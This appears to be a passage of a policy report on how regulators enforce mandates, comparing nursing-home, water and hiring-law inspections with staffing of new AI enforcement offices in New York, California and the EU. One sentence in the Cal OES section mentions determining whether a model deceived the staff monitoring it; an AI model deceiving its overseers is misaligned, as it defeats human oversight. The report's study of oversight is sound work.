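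A company may have a clean record only because no one has inspected it. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports that EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large hazardous waste producers between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661, or 85 percent of those inspected. If violations were as common at the 1,328 sites they did not inspect, about 1,100 of those sites were also breaking the rules.

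A revised federal rule requires states to send EPA their drinking water monitoring data every year. Until now, they have mainly reported violations. Without sending anyone to the states' offices, EPA could use the data to look for violations that states overlooked. States still need the capacity to make this change, and EPA expects the speed of the move to its new data system to depend on their resources.

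### Two inspectors in one kitchen

Even an inspection that happens on time can miss violations. County health departments inspect restaurants against long codes that leave much to the inspector's judgement. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, studied this problem in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), a randomised trial with the health department for Seattle and King County in Washington State. Half of the food inspectors, chosen at random, took part in peer review for more than four months. They visited restaurants in pairs, scored each kitchen separately and then compared their results.

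The pairs of inspectors disagreed 60 percent of the time about what they had just seen. The department used these disagreements to identify the code items that caused the most trouble and to write guidance on them. Ho then compared the two groups across more than 28,000 solo inspections. Peer review increased the number of violations recorded by 17 to 19 percent and appeared to make inspectors more consistent with one another, and King County kept the practice.

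The trial raised the share of violations that a review catches (q in the formula for detection probability) without adding staff. Joint visits take time that inspectors could spend on separate ones, but a 17 percent rise in q makes up for losing roughly one inspection in seven, so a department catches more violations overall if joint visits displace fewer inspections than that. However, the trial counted violations and did not establish that fewer people fell ill. Some of the extra violations may have been minor ones that inspectors used to overlook on purpose.

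### How overloaded agencies ration their work

The easiest way for an agency to choose whom to inspect is to wait for complaints, because other people then look for the problems. In nursing homes, the federal government now gives complaint inspections priority over routine ones. KFF found that routine inspections uncovered three of every four deficiencies in the latest cycle, so a state that falls behind on them to keep up with complaints could miss most of the deficiencies it now finds. It would miss the most in homes where residents cannot complain and have few visitors.

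Complaints also add work, because staff have to sort them. New Jersey's auditor found that more than 80 percent of complaint inspections were late and that officials had misclassified nearly a quarter of the complaints. One incident that called for a visit within three days was not inspected for 215 days. By then a bruise has healed and witnesses may have left, so the inspection is less likely to establish what happened.

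An agency can instead ration inspections openly, by inspecting some firms less thoroughly. In September 2026 CMS introduced a lighter inspection for highly rated nursing homes, which takes about half the usual time and covers fewer residents, according to PALTmed's *CMS Launch Nursing Home Risk-Based Survey Nationwide* (2026). CMS (2026) expects about 12 percent of homes to qualify at first. Halving inspection time for those homes would save about 6 percent of the time spent on routine inspections. If New Jersey has a typical share of such homes, it would save the work of at most half an inspection team. The state has lost four teams, so the industry's hope that the new method will reduce the backlog there looks optimistic.

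Residents' advocates object to using past ratings to decide which homes get lighter inspections. NursingHome411 argues that these ratings are unreliable guides to future care, partly because inspectors often fail to identify poor care. If so, a home can get a lighter inspection because inspectors missed a problem last time, and they are then more likely to miss it again. CMS tried the method in 22 states before adopting it nationally. It allows states to return to the full inspection when a complaint raises concern, but that protection depends on someone complaining.

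Agencies also tend to focus on whatever is easy to count. Nursing homes must have a registered nurse on duty for at least eight hours a day, and they submit payroll records of hours worked, which HHS OIG's *CMS Use of Staffing Data to Inform State Oversight of Nursing Homes* describes as auditable. Yet CMS flags only homes that report no nurse hours, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds CMS Staffing Data Use Falls Short* (2025). A home that reports one hour a day breaks the rule but is not flagged. CMS already has the data to catch it and could change the threshold with little work, but state inspectors would then have to follow up on a longer list.

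Agencies also tend to check documents instead of conduct. After residents died during Hurricane Ida, HHS OIG's *State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness* examined how inspectors review homes' emergency plans. The guidance for inspectors tends to focus more on collecting documents than on assessing their content, according to LeadingAge's *OIG Report on Emergency Preparedness*. A quarter of the state agencies said their inspectors lacked expertise in emergency preparedness when hired. Inspectors without that training can confirm that a home has an evacuation plan but will struggle to judge whether it would get frail residents out of a flooded building, so hiring more of them would not make those judgments better.

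Overloaded agencies also avoid cases that someone will contest. In response to the drinking-water violations of 2023, EPA and the states took formal action at 2,398 systems, about 6 percent of those with a recorded violation, and informal action, such as warning letters, at 27,149. Using formal action sparingly may be reasonable. In the same year, 24,819 systems corrected their violations, ten times as many as faced formal action. Among the systems given priority for enforcement because their violations were serious or persistent, 93 percent served 3,300 people or fewer, and a fine can use up the money a village water system needs for repairs.

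Local officials in flood zones also face pressure to underestimate repair costs. The federal government offers flood insurance only in communities that adopt and enforce building rules for flood-prone areas. If repairs to a house cost at least half its market value, the owner must bring the whole building up to current standards, which can mean raising it off the ground. A local official decides whether repairs reach that threshold, often for many neighbours at once in the weeks after a storm. For a house worth $200,000, an estimate of $99,000 lets the family rebuild as before, while an estimate of $101,000 may cost them tens of thousands of dollars more. By writing the lower figure, the official avoids an appeal and an angry council meeting, and the harm appears only in the next flood.

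Federal officials can penalize a whole community when unpermitted rebuilding is widespread. In 2024 they told Lee County, Florida, and several of its towns that residents would lose discounts on their flood insurance, citing unpermitted rebuilding and poor records after Hurricane Ian. Most of the communities kept the discounts after supplying more documents. The penalty would have affected every insured household, including those that had followed the rules, which helps explain why such threats are hard to carry out.

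### Many approvals and one weak step

A mandate can also fail when nobody is avoiding it. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky followed a federal programme, announced in 1966, to spend about $23 million in Oakland, California, and create some 3,000 jobs. Years later it had created few of those jobs, although almost everyone involved supported the aim. They counted 30 points at which the programme could not continue until someone agreed. Many of these points required agreement from several parties, so the programme needed 70 agreements in all.

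Suppose each agreement has a 95 percent chance of coming through, independently of the others. The chance of getting 20 in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If 70 independent agreements each have a 95 percent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all of them is about 3 percent. Even if each has a 99 percent chance, the chance of reaching all 70 is only about 50 percent.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic as a general forecast because it allows only one attempt at each step, an objection Elinor Bowen made in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982). If officials can retry a failed step once with the same odds, each step's chance of success rises from 0.95 to 0.9975, and the chance of completing all 20 rises from 0.36 to about 0.95. Kentucky's auditor reported the same failure to inspect nursing homes year after year before the state corrected it. Steps also affect one another. In New Jersey,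 the misclassified complaints contributed to the late inspections, so multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would count part of the problem twice.

The drinking-water data suggest a different pattern, in which most failures occur at one step. In the 14 states that EPA checked, only 16 percent of monitoring violations were correctly reported to the federal database. A single step with a success rate of 0.16 reduces the overall chance of success as much as 36 steps at 0.95. In a chain of 20 steps at 0.95, making one step perfect raises the overall chance only from 0.36 to 0.38. Raising the reporting step from 0.16 to 0.95 would multiply the overall chance by about six. The end of EPA's data checks mattered so much because the agency could no longer measure its weakest step, which was the binding constraint on the whole process.

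### How far the comparison with AI rules holds

New York City's hiring law resembles these older mandates fairly closely. The city has no register of covered employers, but it could adapt Virginia's method of searching food permits by obtaining customer lists from the companies that sell screening software, if it has the power to demand them. The law also relies on complaints, which are less likely to reveal violations in hiring than in nursing homes, because a resident's daughter can see that nobody answers the call bell, while an applicant whom a program has ranked too low usually receives a rejection that looks like any other.

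AI regulators also face a shortage of skilled staff. Nurses leave state inspection jobs for private employers, including firms that sell inspections, and Virginia's drinking-water office has trouble hiring engineers for similar reasons. An agency that needs people who can judge the safety of an advanced AI model must recruit from the same small group as the companies it oversees. If it can't hire them, its staff will probably confirm that a company has published a safety framework but be able to say little about whether it would work, as with the emergency plans.

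State water programmes oversee more than 148,000 systems, while the main duties in California's SB 53 apply to only a handful of companies. An office can keep a complete list of those companies, as Kentucky could with its 268 homes. That should make duties with deadlines, such as filing a summary every three months, fairly easy to enforce. Kentucky's recovery gives less reason for confidence about duties that take expert judgement to fulfil, because the state's success was in meeting a deadline.

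Unannounced inspections would also be less useful at an AI developer than at a nursing home, where an inspector can watch a resident eat and look in the medicine cupboard. The evidence of the conduct that matters at a developer is in training records, test results and internal messages, and the company controls access to all of them. An inspector who made a surprise visit to an office or data centre would learn little without the power to demand those records and someone able to read them. King County's method transfers more easily. Two reviewers can assess the same safety framework separately and compare their conclusions, and there are few enough frameworks that an agency could do this for every one.

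Software can also change more completely between inspections than a nursing home does. Conditions in a nursing home can deteriorate quickly, but the building and many of the residents are usually still there 15 months later. If a software company updates its hiring tool every month, an eleven-month-old audit describes a version that is eleven updates out of date. It makes more sense to inspect such a product after each significant change than at fixed intervals, but the agency then needs a reliable way to learn of those changes.

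Violators in the older fields can also lose federal funding or insurance, a form of leverage that the AI laws mostly lack. A nursing home that fails badly enough can lose its Medicare and Medicaid payments, and a town that ignores the flood rules can lose access to federal flood insurance. Under SB 53, California has to go to court to win penalties, which are capped, and large developers, unlike most small water systems, can afford to contest a case for years. An office with few lawyers then has the same reason as an overworked water inspector to settle for a warning letter, even though the developer could easily afford to comply.

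## The agencies assigned to AI rules and their resources

Most of the offices that enforce AI rules in late 2026 are new teams inside old institutions. New York placed its frontier-model office in the department that regulates banks and insurers, California sends incident reports to its disaster agency, and Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia chose their communications regulators. A new team can use the established institution's payroll, lawyers and computer systems, but the institution also has its own priorities, and its budget may not list the AI work separately. New York's office is the best documented because the state set it up in 2026 and had to advertise the posts.

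### New York's two new teams

New York's governor included an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the 2026–27 budget proposal. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (2026), Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), described DIGIT as a stand-alone office that DFS would support and a central body for digital safety. A month later the governor signed the RAISE Act amendment, which created an office inside DFS to handle developers' reports, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). DIGIT is now responsible for that work as part of a wider remit.

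The first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, came on 21 September 2026, almost six months after the amendment and 102 days before the law takes effect. He is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at a Californian AI security company. Spangler reports that Gilman will oversee the law's rollout as deputy director.

DFS advertised two posts under the deputy director in August. The first, New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), offers $127,507 to $160,911 a year and requires ten years' experience, including three in work involving AI. A doctorate can replace seven of the ten years. The assistant director will lead the policy side of reviewing companies' reports and manage "AI experts and policy staff". The second, New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director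 for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), has the same salary and includes developing the plans for systems, staffing and budget, which suggests that those plans were unfinished in August. Neither advertisement gives the size of the team.

The pay may well attract experienced lawyers and policy managers. The AI experts will be harder to recruit, since leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. DFS does not sponsor work visas for the legal and policy posts. If the same rule applies to the AI experts, it will exclude many people trained in machine learning.

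A team of five could do serious work on the office's routine filings, as long as four of them had the skill to question a frontier developer's safety staff. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to send the office a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies are covered in California, which uses the same thresholds. If New York's list is similar, the office will receive 20 to 32 summaries a year. At an assumed 40 hours each, one person working 1,600 hours a year could read all 32. Following up each summary with questions to the company and an independent look at its tests might take 200 hours, which for 32 summaries would require four more people.

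Incident reports are less predictable. The office must review every report that a developer files, but it may choose whether to review reports from the public. This discretion is sensible because a public form for reporting dangerous AI will probably attract many messages about ordinary chatbot mistakes, which a small team can then legally set aside. From 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislature an annual report with recommendations for changing the Act.

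Funding is unlikely to constrain the office. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions and is funded entirely by charges on the companies it regulates. A budget table from PEF, a union of state employees, shows a proposed appropriation of $471 million for 2025–26. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) records $1.7 million for ten new posts enforcing the state's cannabis laws, or $170,000 each. Ten posts at that price would add less than 0.4 percent to DFS's appropriation, and the large developers have to cover the cost. AI specialists would cost more, but even at twice the price the sum would be small.

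DFS has built a specialist team before. Asrow used to run its virtual currency division, and testified that the division's regulatory team had tripled during that time and that enforcement had brought in more than $200 million. That growth took about four years, whereas the RAISE office had little more than three months between its first hire and the date the law took effect.

The Attorney General, Letitia James, employs the lawyers who would take a developer to court. On 17 November 2026, 45 days before the Act takes effect, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE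 Act* (2026) reports that James said hiring was under way. Neither outlet gives a headcount or budget.

Besides the RAISE Act, ASSET will help enforce restrictions on chatbot features that could harm children, bans on distributing harmful intimate images, and a law requiring chatbot operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. It will also lend technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office and draft policy proposals. A parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot will complain to the Attorney General, and the case will be urgent, but few people outside the industry will ever complain about a weak risk assessment. If the unit is short of lawyers, it can most easily postpone the RAISE cases.

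The Act does little to prevent New York from ending up with a well-funded office for reading reports and too few litigators to act on what it finds. It tells the DFS office only to "consider" passing incident reports to the Attorney General. It charges developers for "administering the obligations" in the Act, but does not expressly include the cost of suing them.

### California's disaster agency

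California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) took on its AI duties on 1 January 2026. Nine days earlier, it had sent the state's finance director its *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025), which describes the agency's organisation and internal risks. The report lists seven divisions, including response operations, recovery, homeland security and the Seismic Safety Commission, but does not mention AI. The only risk it identifies is the workforce. About 11 percent of staff are within five years of becoming eligible to retire, nearly 38 percent are 50 or older, and the agency expects more people to leave.

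The internal controls report's omission of AI is weak evidence, because such a report need not cover every new statute. Its warning about staff is stronger evidence, since Cal OES expects disasters and vacancies to strain a workforce that is already under threat. If an AI incident report arrives during a major wildfire, managers handling evacuations will have less time for it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents but sets no deadline for Cal OES to read the reports.

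Emergency managers have relevant skills in alerting other agencies and limiting the damage once people are in danger. Determining whether a model deceived the staff monitoring it takes different skills, and California has not published a comparable account of who at Cal OES would do it. SB 53 also creates no counterpart to ASSET inside the Attorney General's office.

California has a more specialised enforcer for deployers. Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 through Proposition 24, and the agency has since written rules for businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people, including hiring decisions. Businesses must comply with the main duties from January 2027. Proposition 24 guarantees the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. The agency's economic assessment of the rules estimated that the state's privacy law covers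 about 52,000 businesses, though not all of them make such decisions with software. The guaranteed sum comes to roughly $190 per business, and it must also pay for the agency's other privacy work.

### Washington

The United States has no general federal AI law for an agency to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission applies its long-standing ban on unfair and deceptive practices to AI companies as to other businesses. In May 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that the commission was shrinking from about 1,300 staff toward 1,100. The staff cover consumer protection and competition across most of the economy.

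Federal experts on testing frontier models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily, and it cannot fine them. A draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for the center, according to StateScoop, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. This funding could pay for the kind of technical staff that state offices lack, but the bill would also override the state AI laws those offices enforce.

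Federal agencies have had trouble even with AI duties that applied to themselves. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho at Stanford, looked for public evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. It could verify fewer than 40 percent. Many of the requirements called only for a document, such as a plan or a list of the AI systems an agency used.

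Some agencies may have written plans without publishing them, so the true rate could be higher. But listing one's own software is much easier than investigating another organisation's, and the study attributed the poor record to a lack of leadership and resources.

The record improved afterwards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set deadlines for many tasks, and in March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. By December 2024 agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their inventories, over twice as many as a year earlier. Some of that increase must reflect new uses of AI rather than better reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the budget office kept both the chief AI officers and the inventories in its new guidance that April.

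### What the state technology chiefs reported

In a November 2026 survey by the national association of state chief information officers, 56 percent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent considered insufficient staffing a major challenge, StateScoop reports. At least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI initiatives, but many of these officials lacked the staff, money or authority to oversee AI across their governments.

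These figures concern governments' own use of AI. A chief information officer runs the state's computer systems and decides, for example, whether a benefits office may use a chatbot. The job does not include investigating a developer that conceals an incident. A state could have a large AI budget by this measure and nobody enforcing its AI laws, or the reverse. A state with no dedicated AI budget could also still spend heavily on AI, since agencies can buy AI tools out of their general technology funds.

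The survey is still somewhat relevant to enforcement because New York's new operations director will depend on the state's central technology office to develop and maintain the systems that the RAISE Act requires. If such an office is understaffed, an enforcing agency may wait longer for a secure database, regardless of its own budget.

### Europe's missing authorities

The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but fewer than that work on enforcement, because the office also supports research and encourages businesses to adopt AI. A panel of independent scientists advises the office, and national authorities can also ask the panel for help, according to Marcelin.

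In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Office also supervise AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Centralising these cases makes sense if expertise is scarce, since 27 countries would otherwise each need people who understand the same few companies. But a shortage of experts in that office would then affect the whole EU.

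By 2 August 2025, every member state had to designate a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents and impose fines, and a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries with both in place on 17 June 2026. Another twelve, including France and Germany, had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. The remaining six, including Austria and Belgium, had designated neither.

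This count and the March figure measure different things. In March, the Commission's list included single contact points for eight of the 27 countries, but a country can choose its authorities before its contact point appears on that list. The institute's count may also make some countries look less prepared than they are. Spain, for example, set up a specialised AI supervisory agency in 2023 but counts as partial because its notifying authority existed only in a draft law.

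All 27 countries named the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection offices. Austria named 19 and Belgium 20. These bodies already existed and naming them required no new enforcement staff, so designation is a poor measure of capacity. The AI Act requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources but sets no minimum number of posts. The institute's table of authorities has no staffing figures.

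How a country organises supervision affects how many experts it needs. Cyprus gave all the roles to one commissioner, while Ireland designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. A medicines regulator knows more about medical devices than any AI office would, which is a good reason to spread the work. But if each Irish body needs two people who can evaluate an AI system, Ireland has to find 30. Ireland planned a national AI office to coordinate the 15 bodies, and that office could share specialists among them.

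### Why the high-risk rules moved to 2027

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, giving governments 16 more months to prepare. When the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, it cited delays in designating national authorities and developing technical standards.

The standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree, and a standard turns that into tests a company can run. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the date. Without the standards, each company and each inspector has to decide independently what appropriate accuracy means.

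The lack of standards seems to have influenced the delay more than the lack of authorities. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance aids were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The start did not depend on whether countries had appointed anyone to enforce the duties. The EU had also let its bans on certain AI practices take effect in February 2025, six months before countries had to name their authorities, so legislators were evidently willing to have rules in force with nobody to enforce them. Companies and some governments had pressed for a delay because of the cost of compliance, and would have done so even if all 27 countries had been ready.

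The missing authorities would still have caused problems in August 2026. Without a market surveillance authority, a country has nobody to investigate violations, which helps companies that break the rules. Without a notifying authority, it cannot approve certifiers, so companies that need a certificate to comply have to find a certifier abroad and may have to wait.

Colorado, by contrast, postponed its law because legislators disagreed about what it should require of companies, which extra enforcement staff would not have settled. The 2024 act on high-risk AI made the state's Attorney General the only enforcer and was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, legislators could not agree on a rewrite and moved the date to 30 June 2026.

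### Companies per post

The number of companies each official must cover differs greatly between rules for frontier developers and rules for deployers. Few public figures exist for deployer rules, so the table uses the hypothetical city agency with five staff and 20,000 employers, alongside two of the older programmes.

| Programme | Regulated organisations | Posts | Organisations per post |
|---|---|---|---|
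| RAISE office, September 2026 | 5–8 large developers (estimate) | 1 | 5–8 |
| RAISE office with both assistant directors | 5–8 large developers (estimate) | 3 | About 2–3 |
| New Jersey nursing homes | 350 | Up to 40 inspectors in 8 teams | About 9 or more |
| Virginia drinking water | 2,818 | 121 funded posts | 23 |
| Hypothetical city hiring-law agency | 20,000 | 5 | 4,000 |

Even with a single employee, the RAISE office had fewer companies per post than the nursing-home and drinking-water programmes. The city agency would need 7,500 people to match the ratio of three posts for eight developers. No city will hire that many people to check bias audits, so a hiring law has to work even if the agency never examines most employers.

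However, the ratios make the frontier office look better staffed than it is. A village water system has a few wells and a short list of contaminants to test for. A frontier developer may release several models a year, and the evidence about each one can include thousands of test results that only a specialist can interpret. The three posts in the table are also all management posts, and the office still has to fill the jobs below them.

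A very small team is also vulnerable to departures. If a developer hired one person away from an office of three, the office would lose a third of its staff, whereas New Jersey's inspection programme could lose one of its 40 inspectors with little effect.

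## Disclosure rules

A city with one official for every 4,000 employers cannot enforce a hiring law by examining each employer. A disclosure rule, which is a duty to publish information or give it to the people affected, seems to avoid this problem because applicants, journalists and competitors can do much of the work of reading what companies disclose. In the hypothetical city with 20,000 employers, a 40-hour review of each would take 500 people a year. Checking every employer's website for an audit summary, at ten minutes each, would take about two people a year.

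Much of that saving disappears once the agency has to interpret what it finds. It must determine whether each employer without a summary had a duty to publish one, and whether the published summaries are accurate. Suppose 5 percent of the 20,000 employers have posted a summary. If it takes four hours of letters and questions to establish how each of the other 19,000 uses its software, the agency needs 76,000 hours, or about 48 people. It would still have to check the 1,000 published summaries. New York City has run into both problems since it began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023.

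### How employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", but the City Council left the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to define "substantially assist". The department proposed a rule in September 2022 and a second version that December, which modified the definition "to ensure greater focus". Under the final rule, the law applies only if the software's score outweighs or overrules every other factor.

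Whether a tool meets this test depends on how personnel staff use it, so two employers can license identical software and have different duties. Even an employer that wants to comply may find the test hard to apply, because few recruiters assign numerical weights to a score, a CV and a referral. Suppose a recruiter receives 200 applications ranked by software and opens the top 30. The employer's written policy may describe the score as one factor among several, but the other 170 candidates were rejected on the score alone. Those applicants have no way of knowing this, though an investigator might be able to establish it from a log of which files the recruiter opened, if the vendor keeps one and the agency can obtain it.

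An employer does not need approval for its conclusion about whether the law covers it and does not have to file a record of that conclusion, so the agency learns of a mistake only if it investigates. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, write that employers have "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them. This overstates their legal freedom, since an employer that misapplies the test is still in breach, but it is closer to the truth as a description of practice.

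### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, tried to count the employers that had complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and confirmed that 18 employers had published audit reports and 13 had published notices to applicants, including 11 that had published both.

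The 391 employers included 124 with no job open in New York City at the time. Leaving them out hardly changes the result, since 14 of the other 267, or about 5 percent, had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants.

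The 95 percent of these employers with missing documents did not necessarily break the law. The study gives seven possible reasons for a missing document, and several are lawful. An employer may not use this kind of software, may have correctly decided that its use falls outside the test, or may send its notices by email. It may also never have heard of the law, or have an unfavourable audit that it prefers not to publish. The study introduced the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty. A letter from the city would probably be enough for an employer that did not know about the law, but it would do little about one that is hiding an audit on its lawyers' advice.

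Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, emailed the employers for the researchers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply. All 23 may be right, but the researchers had no legal power to check. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed, and the last said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* cites Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, as saying that some employers had stopped using the software altogether. The city had not yet brought any enforcement actions, so the law changed some employers' conduct without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replace the software can also be biased and nobody has to audit them.

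The audits that employers publish are probably the favorable ones. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, regulators look more closely at impact ratios below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below that threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the Cornell sample had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

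These employers had a reason not to publish a summary. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, but a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. The employer must weigh that risk against city fines of at most $546,500 a year, which it will pay only if someone notices the missing summary and proves that the law applied. Because the legal risk is greater for tools with low ratios, the disclosure mandate is weakest for the tools that applicants would most want to know about.

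### How the city looked for violations

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. The State Comptroller's auditors, who examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025, tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls were misdirected and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

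DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). If both came by phone and real callers did no better than the auditors, about eight people tried to complain. That is very few for a city of more than eight million, so repairing the helpline would not have produced many cases.

The department also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32, using documents that anyone could download, and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has proved these violations before a tribunal.

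The choice of companies also weakened the review. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits. The city therefore checked employers that had made some effort to comply and missed the much larger group that had posted nothing on their websites.

Mayuga (2025), the DCWP commissioner at the time, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the city had given it no new resources to make up for this. She described hiring software as outside the agency's scope and promised an "education-first approach". Her complaint about how the Council and the mayor of the day assigned the work is fair, but it does not fully explain the 17 missed problems. The department had a formal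 Enforcement Workbook for such cases and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had already advised it on the rule. The auditors found that the department used neither in its determinations. Following the workbook would have added little work to the reviews it was already doing.

In its reply to the audit, DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the city's technologists, track whether employers renew their audits each year, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about. DCWP said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But an agency that waits for complaints will not find evidence of violations that applicants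 cannot see.

Sources disagree about whether DCWP had the legal power to do more. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no proactive powers of investigation, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could enforce proactively. The two views can be reconciled. Local Law 144 does not create a special power to inspect an employer's records, but it does not limit the city to acting on complaints, and the department needs no legal power to read a public website. It does need legal powers to investigate employers with no audit posted, because only their internal records can show how recruiters used the score. The commissioner may be able to subpoena those records.

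WilmerHale reports that DCWP's budget and staff grew in 2026, and that it gained a new Research and Analytics Division. Samuel Levine, the new commissioner, has an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's October article *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The division's analysts could do the proactive searching that DCWP turned down a year earlier. However, they would have to divide their time between hiring software and problems such as personalised pricing, junk fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, where customers can see the harm on a bill.

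The legal test had not changed when DLA Piper described it to employers in January 2026, so additional staff face the same uncertainty about who is covered. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP, which would run its own online complaint portal and recommend enforcement actions. The bill had seven sponsors that month. People could complain through the portal instead of the 311 helpline, but applicants could not use it to find out whether they have grounds for a complaint.

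### Governments' lists of their own AI

A government should find it easier to get disclosures from its own departments, because it appoints their heads, pays their invoices and can order them to answer. New York City's Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report each year the algorithmic tools they use.

New York City's disclosure of its AI tools is still incomplete. City & State (2023) reported that the State Comptroller's first audit found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and that each agency had developed its own methods. Three years later, the Comptroller's office found that the city had made progress, with definitions, preliminary guidance and a steering committee, but still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on agencies to report their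 own tools, and risk assessments are voluntary.

A spokesperson for the Office of Technology and Innovation replied that the report of March 2026 documented a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more carefully or using more AI, and nobody can tell which without an independent list. The City Council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse these tools and handle public complaints. The budget includes six posts for the office, but by August the city had announced nothing further about its work.

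A 2023 California law, Assembly Bill 302, requires the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies use. The definition covers any system that assists or replaces human decisions with serious consequences, such as those on jobs, housing, health care or criminal justice. It is broader than New York City's test for employers because it does not require that the system assist "substantially". Yet in the first inventory, nearly 200 state bodies reported no such systems.

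CalMatters, a news outlet that covers the state government, questioned this result in May 2025. It noted that California's prisons use software to score people's risk of reoffending, and that the state's unemployment office had used software to flag suspicious claims. At the end of 2020 the unemployment office stopped payments on 1.1 million flagged claims, and the legislature's analysts later estimated that about 600,000 of them were legitimate. Officials may have excluded these systems because a human made the final decision in each case, but the definition expressly includes software that only assists. A broad definition evidently achieves little if each agency decides for itself what it covers and nobody reviews the decision.

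A state can check its agencies' answers against its own purchasing records, which a city dealing with private employers cannot do. The comparison would take a few analysts and no new legal powers. It would miss software that agencies built themselves and AI features that vendors add to products the state already owns.

### Safety frameworks as published promises

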